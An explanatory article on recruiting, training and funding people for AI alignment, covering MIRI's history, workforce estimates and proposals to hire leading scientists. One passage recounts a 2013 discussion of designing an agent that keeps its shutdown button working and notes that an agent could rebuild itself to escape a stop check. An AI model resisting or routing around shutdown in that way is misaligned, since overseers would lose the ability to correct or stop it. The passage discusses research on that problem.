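# The logistics of Friendly AI: recruiting and organising people to work on alignment

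## What is meant by the logistics of Friendly AI?

The logistics of Friendly AI is the work of finding, persuading, training, funding and organising the people who try to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. The people who do this work are more often recruiters, teachers, grantmakers and managers than researchers, and they expect to contribute more by bringing others to the problem than by working on it themselves. The phrase is descriptive, and most people in the field today would say "field-building" instead.

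Friendly AI is the name Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 2001 to advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit, in 2000. Luke Muehlhauser's *So You Want to Save the World* describes about thirty of the unsolved problems in building such a machine. For example, human preferences are inconsistent, so it is unclear how to turn them into a "utility function", a single numerical ranking of outcomes that the machine might act on. It was also unclear how a machine could keep its goals fixed while its understanding of the world changed. Muehlhauser wanted mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers to work on these problems, but he expected that only a limited number of capable ones would.

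The older name has since largely given way to "alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The two ideas overlap, but a system that faithfully carried out a malicious owner's wishes would count as aligned and not as Friendly. The newer word suits experiments better, since a researcher can check whether an existing language model does what its user asked, while Yudkowsky's term described a machine that nobody had built. "AI safety", the label most organisations in the field now use, is broader than either and includes security, misuse and public policy.

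### Meta-work, strategy work and direct work

People who worried about AI often asked Muehlhauser what they could do about it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, answered by dividing the possible work into three kinds. (An existential risk, in his usage, is a risk of human extinction.)

Meta-work means building up money, skills and people that will be useful whatever the solution looks like. One example was Vladimir Nesov, who had done a little original research but had spent most of the previous few years improving his mathematics so that he could later do research full-time. Starting a local discussion group also counts, and so does earning a high salary to give it away.

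Strategy work means finding out which direct work would help most. One strategic question is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a human's, would be safer if it arrived sooner or later. Muehlhauser had argued for later in a paper with Anna Salamon, disagreeing with Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who argued for sooner. Little careful analysis of such questions had been written, and Muehlhauser complained that what existed was scattered across blog posts and mailing lists where busy researchers would never find it.

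Direct work is work on the problem itself, such as designing an AI with safe goals or a "box" from which a dangerous AI could not escape. Muehlhauser also counted political action as direct work, including campaigns to regulate or ban AGI.

He meant meta-work to fund strategy work, and strategy work to show which direct work was worth doing. In 2012 he thought the field was still at an early stage of strategy and that most researchers were unsure which interventions would help. He advised anyone who stayed with meta-work to send a small sum, say $15 a month, to strategy or direct work as well. Experience around the Singularity Institute suggested that people who did only meta-work for a while had a good chance of never doing anything else. In the comments he attributed this more to habit than to forgetfulness.

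Muehlhauser admitted that "the lines between them are fuzzy". In his example, a group raises awareness of AI risk to collect money, which is meta-work, and spends the money on strategy work. If the strategists then conclude that a particular political campaign needs more awareness-raising, the same activity becomes direct work. Funding appears under all three of his headings. Persuading AI researchers to care about safety looks like recruitment, but he listed it under direct work, having left it out of his first draft. One reader pointed out that technical work would also yield strategic insight, because attempting the mathematics is a good way to learn how hard the problem is.

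### Where logistics fits

The tasks of logistics all lead to research that somebody else does. Most of them are meta-work, but meta-work also includes practising mathematics alone, which is not logistics. Logistics also includes persuading researchers, which Muehlhauser put in a different category, and some of what he called strategy work, such as splitting an article into small jobs for the Institute's volunteers and "remote researchers".

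Finding people means locating, for example through student groups, those who could do alignment research but may never have heard of it. Persuading them means giving them reasons to leave, or not to start, another career. Training covers courses, fellowships and supervised first projects. The sequence from a first course to a first job is called the "talent pipeline". Funding pays the researchers and the people who find and train them. Organising means deciding who works on what, in which institution and under whose guidance. Money alone does not remove some of the limits on this, since an experienced researcher can supervise only so many beginners well.

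Logistics is harder to judge than research. A researcher can point to a result, but a training programme can't take credit for every graduate who works in alignment, because some of them would have found such jobs anyway. What matters is the programme's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Timing also complicates the comparison. In *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser asked whether the next ten years would bring more research progress if people spent seven of them raising funds and improving the general standard of reasoning, and then hired more and better researchers, or if they concentrated on research at once.

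Three organisations recur in accounts of the subject. The Singularity Institute, which tried to assemble a team to build Friendly AI, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker that supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, by one field-builder's estimate. MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a period of supervised work.

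Logistics does not include agreements between governments or companies to slow AI down, though people also describe these as coordination. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the heads of other AI companies called for a slowdown, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). By then, more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help slow development, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. Such an agreement would change how fast companies build more powerful systems, whereas logistics changes how many people work on making those systems safe and how well they do it. The two overlap when a programme trains people for policy work, because its graduates may end up drafting these agreements.

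### How many people work in the field?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed recent headcount. It is measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to one person's full working time or part-time shares that add up to it. Stephen McAleese had earlier estimated about 400 FTEs for 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. For September 2025 he estimated about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

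He listed every AI safety organisation he could find, checked each one's team page, LinkedIn staff and published output, and made what he called an intuitive guess at its number of FTEs. This gave 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organisations. More than half of the technical organisations he listed have five FTEs or fewer. The largest is the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40.

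McAleese then fitted curves to the data from 2010 to 2025. For technical work, an exponential curve fitted best, with the number of organisations growing by 24% a year and the number of FTEs by 21%, a rate that would double the workforce in just over three and a half years. For non-technical work, he estimated that both grew by about 30% a year, but he based this on a straight-line fit. A straight line has no constant percentage growth rate, so the 30% must be some sort of average and is less reliable than the technical figures.

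The 21% is uncertain because the totals for 2022 and 2025 are not directly comparable. The later list includes more organisations, some of which already existed in 2022. Taken at face value, the rise from 300 to 600 technical FTEs is growth of 26% a year, which is probably too high. The technical organisations on his 2025 list that date from 2022 or earlier account for 386 FTEs. If each had been at its listed size in 2022, the field would have grown from 386 to 604, or about 16% a year. That is probably too low, since fast-growing organisations such as Anthropic would have had fewer safety researchers in 2022. The fitted rate falls between these two estimates.

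The same assumption, that every organisation had its present staff from the day it was founded, distorts the estimates for earlier years more. McAleese's curve implied around 50 technical FTEs in 2015. A reader who was around then remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Another reader compared the curve with data on capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful, and thought that field was growing by roughly 30 to 40% a year. If so, safety researchers are a shrinking share of all AI researchers even though their number is growing.

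A more basic objection came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley, who pointed out that McAleese had really estimated the number of people at AI safety organisations. Many academics work on the same problems without using the label, and several Chinese institutes that do use it were missing. The researcher put his own centre at about 18 technical FTEs, where McAleese had 10. McAleese agreed that his method misses, for example, a researcher who splits the week between testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and developing new alignment methods. He also overcounted in places. He entered the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge at 25 FTEs, but one of its members thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of advanced AI. The Berkeley researcher expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting,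 which seems right for technical research but is less obvious for policy, where many of the listed institutes have much wider interests.

Another drawback of McAleese's count is that it has no category for logistics. It lists MATS, with 20 FTEs, under technical research and Open Philanthropy, with 15, under non-technical "research". The figure of 600 technical FTEs therefore includes some people whose job is to produce researchers, and the count doesn't show how many people work full-time on logistics. The non-technical list does show how much the field has widened since Muehlhauser drew up his three kinds of work. In 2012 he knew of no group campaigning to regulate or ban AGI. McAleese lists 20 FTEs at Pause AI and 10 at ControlAI, both founded in 2023, and reclassifies MIRI from technical research to advocacy in 2024.

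Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of the whole field for 2026. A field-builder who reviewed the literature on hiring that April listed a reliable headcount as missing information. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) published a partial count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* After four large AI companies declined to give her staff numbers, she relied on Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, roughly 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but offered no figures of their own.

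McAleese counted only 105 full-time-equivalent staff at these companies, including non-technical staff, and none at xAI. Hiring between September 2025 and March 2026 may explain part of the gap, but different definitions probably explain more. Glass.ai's broader count included security staff, temporary fellows and people who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. McAleese counted governance staff and teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Adding the two totals would give a meaningless number, because a person can be a safety employee under one definition but not the other.

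The field is small on any of these counts, and its members disagree about how much that matters. McAleese compared it with the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, which he estimated had about 3,000 researchers each, and concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. His figures are rough because he got them from ChatGPT with web search. The people on both projects also had a far clearer idea of what they were building than alignment researchers have. A reader replied that a few thousand might be enough, but that too few would be a much worse mistake than too many.

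## How did the Singularity Institute try to build a Friendly AI team?

The Singularity Institute wanted a small team of exceptional people to build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky thought a job advertisement would be useless, because the professional skills he needed did not exist yet. He looked for proof of talent and fast learning, such as medals from the olympiads, the international contests for school pupils in mathematics, programming and the sciences. When a reader suggested recruiting from Google, Intel, IBM and DARPA, the US military's research agency, he called this "not nearly high-end enough".

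### Blogs and a house in Santa Clara

Yudkowsky first spent several years writing essays about how to reason well, partly to recruit a team. He published them on a blog called Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, a discussion site, which he thought was probably as close as he could get to a job advertisement. An intelligent person who read all the essays should be able to dismiss the existing AGI projects, so the essays helped to screen recruits as well as attract them.

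Around 2011, a reader complained that all this effort had apparently not brought the Institute even one full-time Friendly AI researcher. A researcher close to the Institute did not dispute this and replied that more and more talented mathematicians and computer scientists were interested, and some had begun doctorates in AI, but there was hardly a core team or research programme for them to join. The researcher said that with plenty of money, the Institute could recruit "pretty competent researchers" from people it already knew, but was less confident about recruiting world-class talent, and mentioned that the Manhattan Project had employed 21 present or future Nobel laureates.

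The blogging had also kept Yudkowsky away from research. He was writing a book on rationality, which he considered a higher priority than writing up his "timeless decision theory", a proposed account of how an agent should choose between actions. Another reader disagreed with this order, thinking that good technical papers would attract and keep one-in-a-million people better than a popular book could. There is some support for this view, because discussions of decision theory on LessWrong got a group of people interested in the subject, and some of them became research associates of the Institute. But they had presumably come to the site for the essays, so it is hard to separate the effect of the technical work from that of the popular writing.

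The visiting fellows were a broader group than the team Yudkowsky had in mind. In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers gathered in a house in Santa Clara, California, to learn and to work on projects about existential risk. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Salamon (2009) invited more people to come at any time of year. ("SIAI" was the Institute's abbreviation then.) She wanted people who could get things done, took rationality seriously and cared about existential risk. Brilliance at mathematics or philosophy was one of fourteen optional extras, along with management experience, web design and a legal background. The Institute covered room, board and, if necessary, airfare, and paid nothing else.

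Salamon knew of capable people who had not written in because they doubted they were good enough, and she asked readers to let the Institute decide. Around 2002, Yudkowsky had written a page for would-be Friendly AI programmers, in which he warned that even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. Several readers told Salamon that the page had discouraged them or made them think the Institute wanted only geniuses and donors. Yudkowsky answered that he had been describing the final programming team, not everyone who might be useful, and he admitted that Salamon could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could.

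Fellows who described their stay in comments under a recruiting notice had enjoyed it, though satisfied fellows were probably more likely to comment. A software developer from Sweden spent five weeks of holiday there, working on a conference website, a forecasting tool and some papers. He or she later came back to find a programming job nearby and donate part of the salary. Another fellow returned as a volunteer and mostly wrote, including academic papers. Little of this was research on how to build a Friendly AI. One former fellow recalled urging the others to map out the problems such a machine would pose, and mostly being told to leave all thinking about Friendliness to Yudkowsky. Later fellows drew up lists of hundreds of problems, but they had not worked out which ones mattered and were in no hurry to publish them.

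### Harry Potter and a summer camp

By 2012 Muehlhauser was running the Institute, and he aimed its recruiting at young people. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), he argued that they are more open to radical ideas such as AI risk and don't yet have a career or status to protect. He also believed they were better at inventing new mathematics, which Friendly AI would need.

Readers disputed the last point. One cited a 1988 review by Simonton, which put the peak of mathematicians' output in their late twenties or early thirties, followed by a fall to less than a quarter of the maximum, although the average quality of a contribution did not change with age. The same reader then recalled once citing other studies that found middle-aged scientists the most productive. Somebody else noticed that the 1988 review relied on much older data. Another reader asked whether the Institute would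 turn away the physicist Edward Witten, who was 60, and was told it would not. Muehlhauser's other reasons concern people's willingness to join, and they hold whether or not mathematicians decline with age.

Muehlhauser considered *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's retelling in which Harry thinks like a scientist, one of the best tools for reaching this audience. He reported that a surprisingly large proportion of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it, but he gave no figures and named nobody who had come to work on Friendly AI because of it. He planned to print the first few chapters cheaply in Taiwan and distribute them to leading departments, and to send bright students *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays from Oxford University Press. One reader said they would have looked at the first pages of any book that arrived, even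 the Book of Mormon, but another warned that unsolicited books would look like spam from cranks.

SPARC was a free summer programme on rationality for high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability, and it cost roughly $30,000 to run. The 2012 camp was scheduled for 6 to 13 August. It had no classes on existential risk, and Muehlhauser expected it to draw students towards "efficient altruism in general", so any benefit to AI would be indirect. The organisers filled the camp by posting invitations to students they wanted. They relied heavily on contest results to choose whom to invite, partly because contestants form a community in which the instructors already had some credibility.

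A reader asked why the Institute needed its own camp when existing mathematics camps such as Ross and PROMYS had experienced teachers and more money, and the Institute could approach their students a few years later. The Institute's side replied that those camps did not teach what SPARC taught or put students in contact with the Institute. They also asked the reader how to measure SPARC's effectiveness, and the reader could not think of a good measure. No measure could have given a quick answer, since a student who was sixteen in 2012 would not normally have finished a doctorate until the early 2020s.

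### The plan of June 2012

In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), Muehlhauser described the people he wanted on the team. They needed mathematical ability at about the level of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, because the work would require a lot of new mathematics. They had to be trustworthy, since most of the work would be on the design of AI systems and could be dangerous in the hands of people less concerned with safety. They also had to be altruistic, because the fate of humanity might depend on them, and unusually determined, because the problem was so hard. Muehlhauser wanted them to be deeply committed to reducing AI risk, so that Google or a hedge fund could not hire them away and gain their knowledge. He also wanted them to be unusually rational, to avoid philosophical confusion and help the group stay together.

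The number of people on Earth who met all these conditions, he wrote, "may be very close to 0", especially because of the one about commitment. The Institute would therefore have to create some. Mathematical ability seemed harder to change than the other traits, so he started from there:

1. Find people with enough mathematical ability.
2. Train them on AI risk and rationality.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
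4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined of those, perhaps with some further training.
5. Try them out for three months and keep the best few.

A plan like this loses people at every step. One commenter estimated that there were fewer than 500 olympiad medallists a year. If one in ten became committed, and one in ten of those had the right character, no more than five a year would reach the three-month trial. Muehlhauser gave no rates, so these are only illustrative, but they show why the Institute needed either a very large intake or very effective training.

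The Institute insisted on character because a talented team might succeed at building the wrong thing. The reader who had complained about the blogs also asked how able a team would have to be before its attempt did more good than harm. The researcher close to the Institute thought talent was probably the wrong variable, because more able people are more likely to achieve bad outcomes as well as good ones. The researcher thought it mattered more whether members would abandon a design they could not show to be safe. This did not reassure the reader, because even after decades of practice cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong, and proving an AI Friendly looked harder.

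Some of the traits also conflict. One commenter on the plan argued that a highly rational person would be uncertain about morality, and about whether AI risk was the best cause to work on, and so might not look especially altruistic or committed. In that case, the commenter thought, the Institute should prefer rationality. The same commenter said the team seemed to consist of one philosopher, Yudkowsky, and a group of mathematicians, and asked how the others would catch his mistakes. If the Institute could not recruit a second person of his type, the commenter argued, that was enough reason not to build the team. This second objection seems to me the most serious one to the plan's list of traits, because a proof of safety is no help if it starts from a wrong idea of what "safe" means.

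### The argument about olympiads

Many of the comments were about the olympiads. A defender of the contests asked whether anyone knew a better predictor of raw mathematical ability than the IMO, the Putnam (a contest for undergraduates in North America) or a perfect score on the mathematics SAT at an early age. Someone suggested past achievement in original research, and the reply was that few young people have any and that members of graduate admissions committees considered most student research bad. Even when the research is good, the adviser may have chosen the problem and guided the student through it, whereas contests are at least standardised and widely available.

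Critics replied that the contests measure the wrong thing. One quoted a Fields medallist who compared them with spelling bees, whose winners do not necessarily become good writers. A former competitor in the programming olympiad, by then working on a doctorate, had found that skill at small problems did not necessarily carry over to assembling a body of work or predicting which direction would be fruitful. People in the field now call the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones without guidance "research taste". Contests give no practice in it, because somebody else has chosen the questions and knows that they have answers. Olympiad winners would also need five to ten years of further study before they could do basic research. The defenders accepted the delay and proposed using that time to interest the winners in rationality and existential risk.

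Paul Christiano, an IMO silver medallist, was already a research associate of the Institute, and one commenter wondered whether the enthusiasm for medals came from him. An insider replied that they had been "IMO fetishists" before they met him. Another commenter, evidently Christiano himself, explained that "medal-winning level" was a loose description of general ability. He said that most people at that level have no medal and that some medallists are below it, and he called himself a very marginal medallist. This makes the criterion more reasonable, but it also means the Institute would miss most of the people it wanted if it looked only at lists of winners.

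One critic had assumed that companies were already courting these students. A gold medallist answered that nobody had contacted them about a project in twenty years, and a recent silver medallist had a similar experience. But a silver medallist from the programming olympiad had heard from many companies, mostly in quantitative finance and technology. These three anecdotes are weak evidence that the Institute had less competition for young mathematicians than for young programmers.

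Another critic doubted that the team needed mathematicians. The critic pointed out that the Wright brothers' most powerful tool was a wind tunnel, and that engineers such as Konrad Zuse and Tommy Flowers built early computers without relying on Turing's theory. Someone replied that public-key cryptography began as pure mathematics, and that a team without mathematicians might fail to recognise such a result when it needed one. The critic had a point, since Muehlhauser himself expected most of the work to be on the design of AI systems. Even a perfect test of mathematical ability would have covered only one of his six traits. A commenter who had won a science olympiad medal said that two former teammates were studying medicine "to make money".

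### Secrecy, donors and management

Muehlhauser's demand for trustworthiness implied that the team would keep much of its work secret. At a meeting in October 2013, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky estimated that about a tenth of the work would be getting the machine's goals right. The rest would be building everything else rigorously enough for those goals to survive as the machine improved itself. Most of what the team learned could therefore help someone who wanted a powerful AI but did not care about its goals.

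Readers of the 2012 plan thought the Institute would lose allies by working in secret and running its own project. Once it was competing with other AGI developers, they could dismiss its warnings as self-serving. One reader argued that an employee who left for Google might even be useful there, by telling the Institute about dangers inside the company. Another thought that if safety depended on half a dozen people never leaking anything, the Institute should not, by its own standards, be trying to build a Friendly AI. One commenter imagined a donor backing away slowly after being told that the Institute was training high-school students because it could find no researchers it trusted, that the project leader had written a fantastic Harry Potter story, and that all progress was secret.

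A reader suggested, however, that people might take the Institute more seriously if it showed that it knew something about AI design. To do this, it would have to publish some of the research. Muehlhauser also had a reason besides preventing leaks to want commitment, since losing any member would badly hurt a team of this size.

One potential funder was already unconvinced. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell, which evaluates charities, to look at the Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then a co-executive director of GiveWell, explained why it would not recommend donations. The Institute had, or had once had, "multiple properties that I associate with ineffective organizations", and he saw no specific evidence that its staff were well suited to the tasks they had set themselves. Given its finances, he thought withholding money would probably help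 its mission more than giving it. He also doubted the goal, and if he was right, better recruits could only slightly improve the odds of a good outcome. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if the Institute had a formal argument that its AI was Friendly and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it.

Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or mistaken in ways the Institute had never clearly explained in writing. Much of his team plan is about administration. He reported rapid progress over the previous nine months, including a donor database, a strategic plan and an office that the staff actually used. The Institute was still hiring a professional bookkeeper and writing standard policies that would make a tax audit less disruptive.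 He called such things boring but incredibly important. This work also shows how far the organisation was from being able to manage the project it had in mind.

### Workshops and a problem to hand out

In early 2013, the year the Institute became MIRI, Muehlhauser moved its focus from strategy to technical research. He did so partly because nobody else seemed likely to do the technical work, and because he expected some strategic insights to come only from attempting it. Technical problems also attracted the most capable people more easily than strategy did, and academics were more interested in them. Other groups could now do the Institute's other work. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had begun inside the Institute, took over much of the rationality training and community-building.

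MIRI's new method was to hold research workshops. At the October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said his strategy was to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems that had to be solved before a Friendly AI could be built, and to find the money to pay them. MIRI's staff approached technical people who might want to attend a workshop, and Muehlhauser invited some participants to a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI strategy. Participants came to the workshops to do research themselves. Yudkowsky had little hope that MIRI could make some other AGI project safe by giving it MIRI's results decades later.

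A workshop needs a problem that newcomers can start on, and readers of the 2012 plan had already complained that Friendly AI was too vague. One reader proposed extracting small mathematical problems and paying outsiders to solve them, since they would need no training in AI or rationality. Another pointed out that it is hard to know which problems are representative before exploring the subject. In 2012, Muehlhauser wanted a list of open problems to attract even people who did not think AI risk was important. More than a year later, describing such problems was still on Yudkowsky's list of next actions.

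MIRI's best example was the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose a machine will replace itself with an improved version only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version will act on whatever it proves, so the old one must prove that anything the new one proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this if both reason in the same formal system. The theorem implies that a system can prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. The machine therefore can't prove in advance that all of its successor's conclusions will be true. It could do so for a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation would be weaker than the last.

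Yudkowsky did not think this was necessarily a big obstacle to building an AI. He thought a future theory might avoid it, or that it might have a simple solution. He valued it because it was "crisp" enough for other people to work on, and he had found it extremely difficult to isolate other problems like that. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the meeting, had heard this explanation several times and still thought Yudkowsky meant a small obstacle that any solution would have to overcome. A recruit could easily have made the same mistake and spent years on an exercise, believing it was the central problem.

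The meeting also showed how hard it was to hand out other problems. Yudkowsky proposed designing an agent that keeps its own shutdown button working as it modifies itself. Steinhardt suggested a program that reads a zero or a one every thousand steps and stops when it reads a one. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the computer and not of the agent, which could build itself a new computer without it. He wanted an agent with a goal, such as stacking red blocks as high as possible, that would still not put its hand between a person and the button. After several more attempts, Steinhardt concluded that the hard version depended on other problems, including how an AI should reason about its own place in the world, and that it was too early to work on it.

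Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic, was also there and thought MIRI was making this too difficult. He thought that if MIRI explained in plain English why a problem mattered, able people would work out the rest. Yudkowsky doubted it. He expected to do most of the work on a problem before somebody else could finish it, and he estimated that stating the Löbian obstacle was perhaps half of the total work. If he was right, each new recruit would need much of his time, and the shortage of people who could frame problems would limit the team more than the shortage of mathematicians.

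The participants also disagreed about whom to invite. Steinhardt was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Karnofsky, who favoured an open field over one hand-picked team, wanted MIRI to spend more time with AI researchers and less with whichever academics happened to pay attention. In Yudkowsky's experience, people who invented theories of Friendly AI did not then try to break them, as computer security specialists routinely do with their own designs. Karnofsky thought they had not taken the subject seriously enough to try. Amodei noticed that all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, where there were hardly any experts to compare him with. Steinhardt advised ignoring the quality of newcomers' proposals for at least their first hundred hours and looking at their general skills instead. That is sensible for any new field, and it would have kept MIRI from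 rejecting good people because their first ideas resembled everyone else's.

### Who arrived

Christiano came closest to the person described in the 2012 plan. He had the olympiad medal, and in June 2012 a commenter thought he was much more involved with the Institute than its other research associates. At a workshop in November 2012 he produced a result in what Muehlhauser called "probabilistic metamathematics". Logicians have long known that a consistent formal system cannot fully define truth for its own statements, and Christiano's work suggested that this limit comes from demanding infinite precision. Yudkowsky thought the result was a good example of the kind of idea that might get round the Löbian obstacle. By October 2013 Christiano had presented the latest version at Harvard and was preparing a journal article. But he was already an associate before the workshop, so the Institute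 didn't find him through it.

Benja Fallenstein, the other newcomer singled out in the Open Philanthropy transcript, had by October 2013 spent many weeks inventing and revising ideas about Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if Fallenstein developed the skills he had found missing in others, but he would believe it when he saw it.

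## Can leading scientists be hired to work on alignment?

MIRI mostly looked for young people it could turn into alignment researchers. Some LessWrong readers thought somebody should instead pay scientists who had already proved their ability enough to switch to alignment. They mentioned Terence Tao most often, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

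Greg Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, proposed offering such people about $5 million each to spend a year on alignment, whether or not they got results. Some contracts might last only three months, and the pay might go as high as $1 billion. He would invite Fields medallists, Nobel laureates, champion programmers and anyone else whom a panel of alignment researchers wanted on its "dream team". They would start with a two-week retreat, reading in the first week and talking to alignment researchers in the second. Those who became interested could then take a sabbatical from their usual jobs. To keep employers happy, the fellowship might pay them too. For example, UCLA could get $5 million alongside $10 million for Terence Tao.

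Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had a similar hope but meant to wait. On the company's podcast in 2022, he said that as AGI came closer it might be best to stop improving the systems for a while and have the world's best minds analyse them, perhaps even proving things about them mathematically. He compared this group to the Avengers superhero team and said he had already talked to Tao about it. Colbourn worried that nobody would recognise the right moment, and wanted to assemble the group at once. P., an anonymous LessWrong user, also objected, in a draft letter to Hassabis, that competitors would overtake DeepMind if it paused, and that theory takes time. People trying to build AGI at least had a mathematical description of a general intelligence with unlimited computing power, P. wrote, but alignment had nothing comparable.

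Colbourn developed his plan between November 2021 and November 2022 and approached people and organisations that might run it. None was keen enough to try even the two-week retreat, and he thought fear of doing harm was probably one reason. He was about to publish when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. AI safety lost a large funder, and talk of spending so much money seemed inappropriate. By the time he published, in March 2023, he considered a worldwide moratorium on AGI more urgent. His plan remained untested, so the evidence comes from smaller offers and from other sciences.

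### What money has bought so far

A LessWrong reader asked Yudkowsky whether he would seriously consider hiring Tao. Yudkowsky answered that MIRI would "absolutely pay him if he showed up" and wanted to work on the problem. But whenever he asked about trying something like this, his advisers told him that money could not get people of Tao's standing to work on problems that didn't interest them. He added that "we have already extensively verified" that offering money did not work particularly well for university professors.

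Yudkowsky had evidence about professors but only advice about Tao. Another reader asked whether Tao had declined an offer or MIRI had assumed he would. P. concluded that Yudkowsky had not emailed Tao.

Attempts to recruit professors are known only second-hand. One commenter recalled that MIRI had once paid accomplished academics to engage with its work. Another had heard that Open Philanthropy tried something similar and got useless research. A third wrote that a few leading academics in machine learning and computer science had received offers of more than $500,000 a year, and that such people often refuse because they are used to offers of that size. None of the three named anyone or described the terms, so it is impossible to tell whether the academics disliked the subject, the employer or the job.

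MIRI had also made itself hard to join. At about this time, it advertised for research fellows but required applicants to have attended at least one of its workshops. It also recommended going to several local meetings and posting original ideas on its forum. Critics calculated that the nearest such meeting was six hours by car from Tao's office. A former MIRI employee who had worked on recruitment instead attributed the half-hearted effort to a lack of managers to look after more staff. A better-run employer might have had more success with the same money.

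Hedge funds have hired mathematicians away from universities. A commenter on P.'s post mentioned Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve a long-standing problem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions and left academia for the fund Renaissance Technologies. The Chinese company Huawei has recruited four Fields medallists, but Colbourn pointed out that they all still work on subjects close to their earlier research. Kumar is the better precedent for alignment, because Huawei's recruits changed employers but not subjects.

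These examples also suggest that high salaries have the least appeal to the mathematicians still at universities, since many of them could already have gone into finance. Offering them more money may not help. Colbourn answered that they might have turned down money for themselves without considering what else it could do. A mathematician with $5 million could pay for scholarships or found an institute. Others thought that someone who refused to work for a hedge fund might still accept the same salary to help prevent a catastrophe. Both suggestions are plausible, but the second works only if the person already believes in the catastrophe, in which case money is not the main inducement.

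One of Colbourn's readers named the Manhattan Project and the British codebreakers of the Second World War as successful teams of geniuses, but found no sign that large salaries had attracted them. Another, who had a master's degree in computer science from Oxford, offered to work on alignment for a year for $250,000, and Colbourn asked for proof that the reader was worth it. A large public offer would probably bring many more such replies, which somebody would have to read.

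### How to ask

An offer can also do harm. One commenter had seen people react badly to very large offers and thought that some would see such an offer as a bribe, which might permanently damage relations. The commenter expected that better wording could avoid this. Colbourn's plan for a prestigious fellowship, run by a well-known university or institute, was partly meant to solve this problem.

P. drafted an email to Tao in 2022 and asked LessWrong for objections before sending it. In the draft, P. told Tao that Hassabis and Yudkowsky both wanted him, and that AGI would deeply affect him and his family. Readers found it pushy. One said the email sounded as if Tao ought to take orders from people P. admired, and that it gave him no reason to trust their judgement. Another observed that cranks already pester Tao on his blog, and that he sensibly ignores them. A third warned that famous people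 have limited patience, so each clumsy approach makes the next less likely to work, and suggested going through people Tao already listened to.

P. then learned that someone with a much better chance was about to contact Tao. The outcome is not public. Tao later took an interest in AI and praised DeepMind's results on mathematical olympiad problems, but a LessWrong reader who followed his comments found that he wrote mainly about what the systems could already do. An interest in AI as a tool for mathematics does not automatically lead to work on alignment.

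### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) measured how much research money it takes to get scientists to switch topics. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists usually choose the subjects of their NIH grants themselves, but the agency also holds competitions on narrow topics, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, and sets aside roughly $2–3 million for each competition.

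Myers compared the topic of each competition with what scientists had published before, and looked at who applied. A scientist whose earlier work is far from the topic has to change more to compete. Seeing how far scientists were willing to move for different amounts of money let him estimate how much would compensate them for a given change. Myers (2019) explained in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%. Changes of that size are common, but the sum is much larger than the NIH's usual grants. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the cost of a one-standard-deviation change at an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funding.

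*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that money had some effect on who applied, but the similarity of the new topic to a scientist's earlier work had far more. Being in the most similar 1% of scientists had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The people who respond to a new topic are therefore overwhelmingly those already doing similar work.

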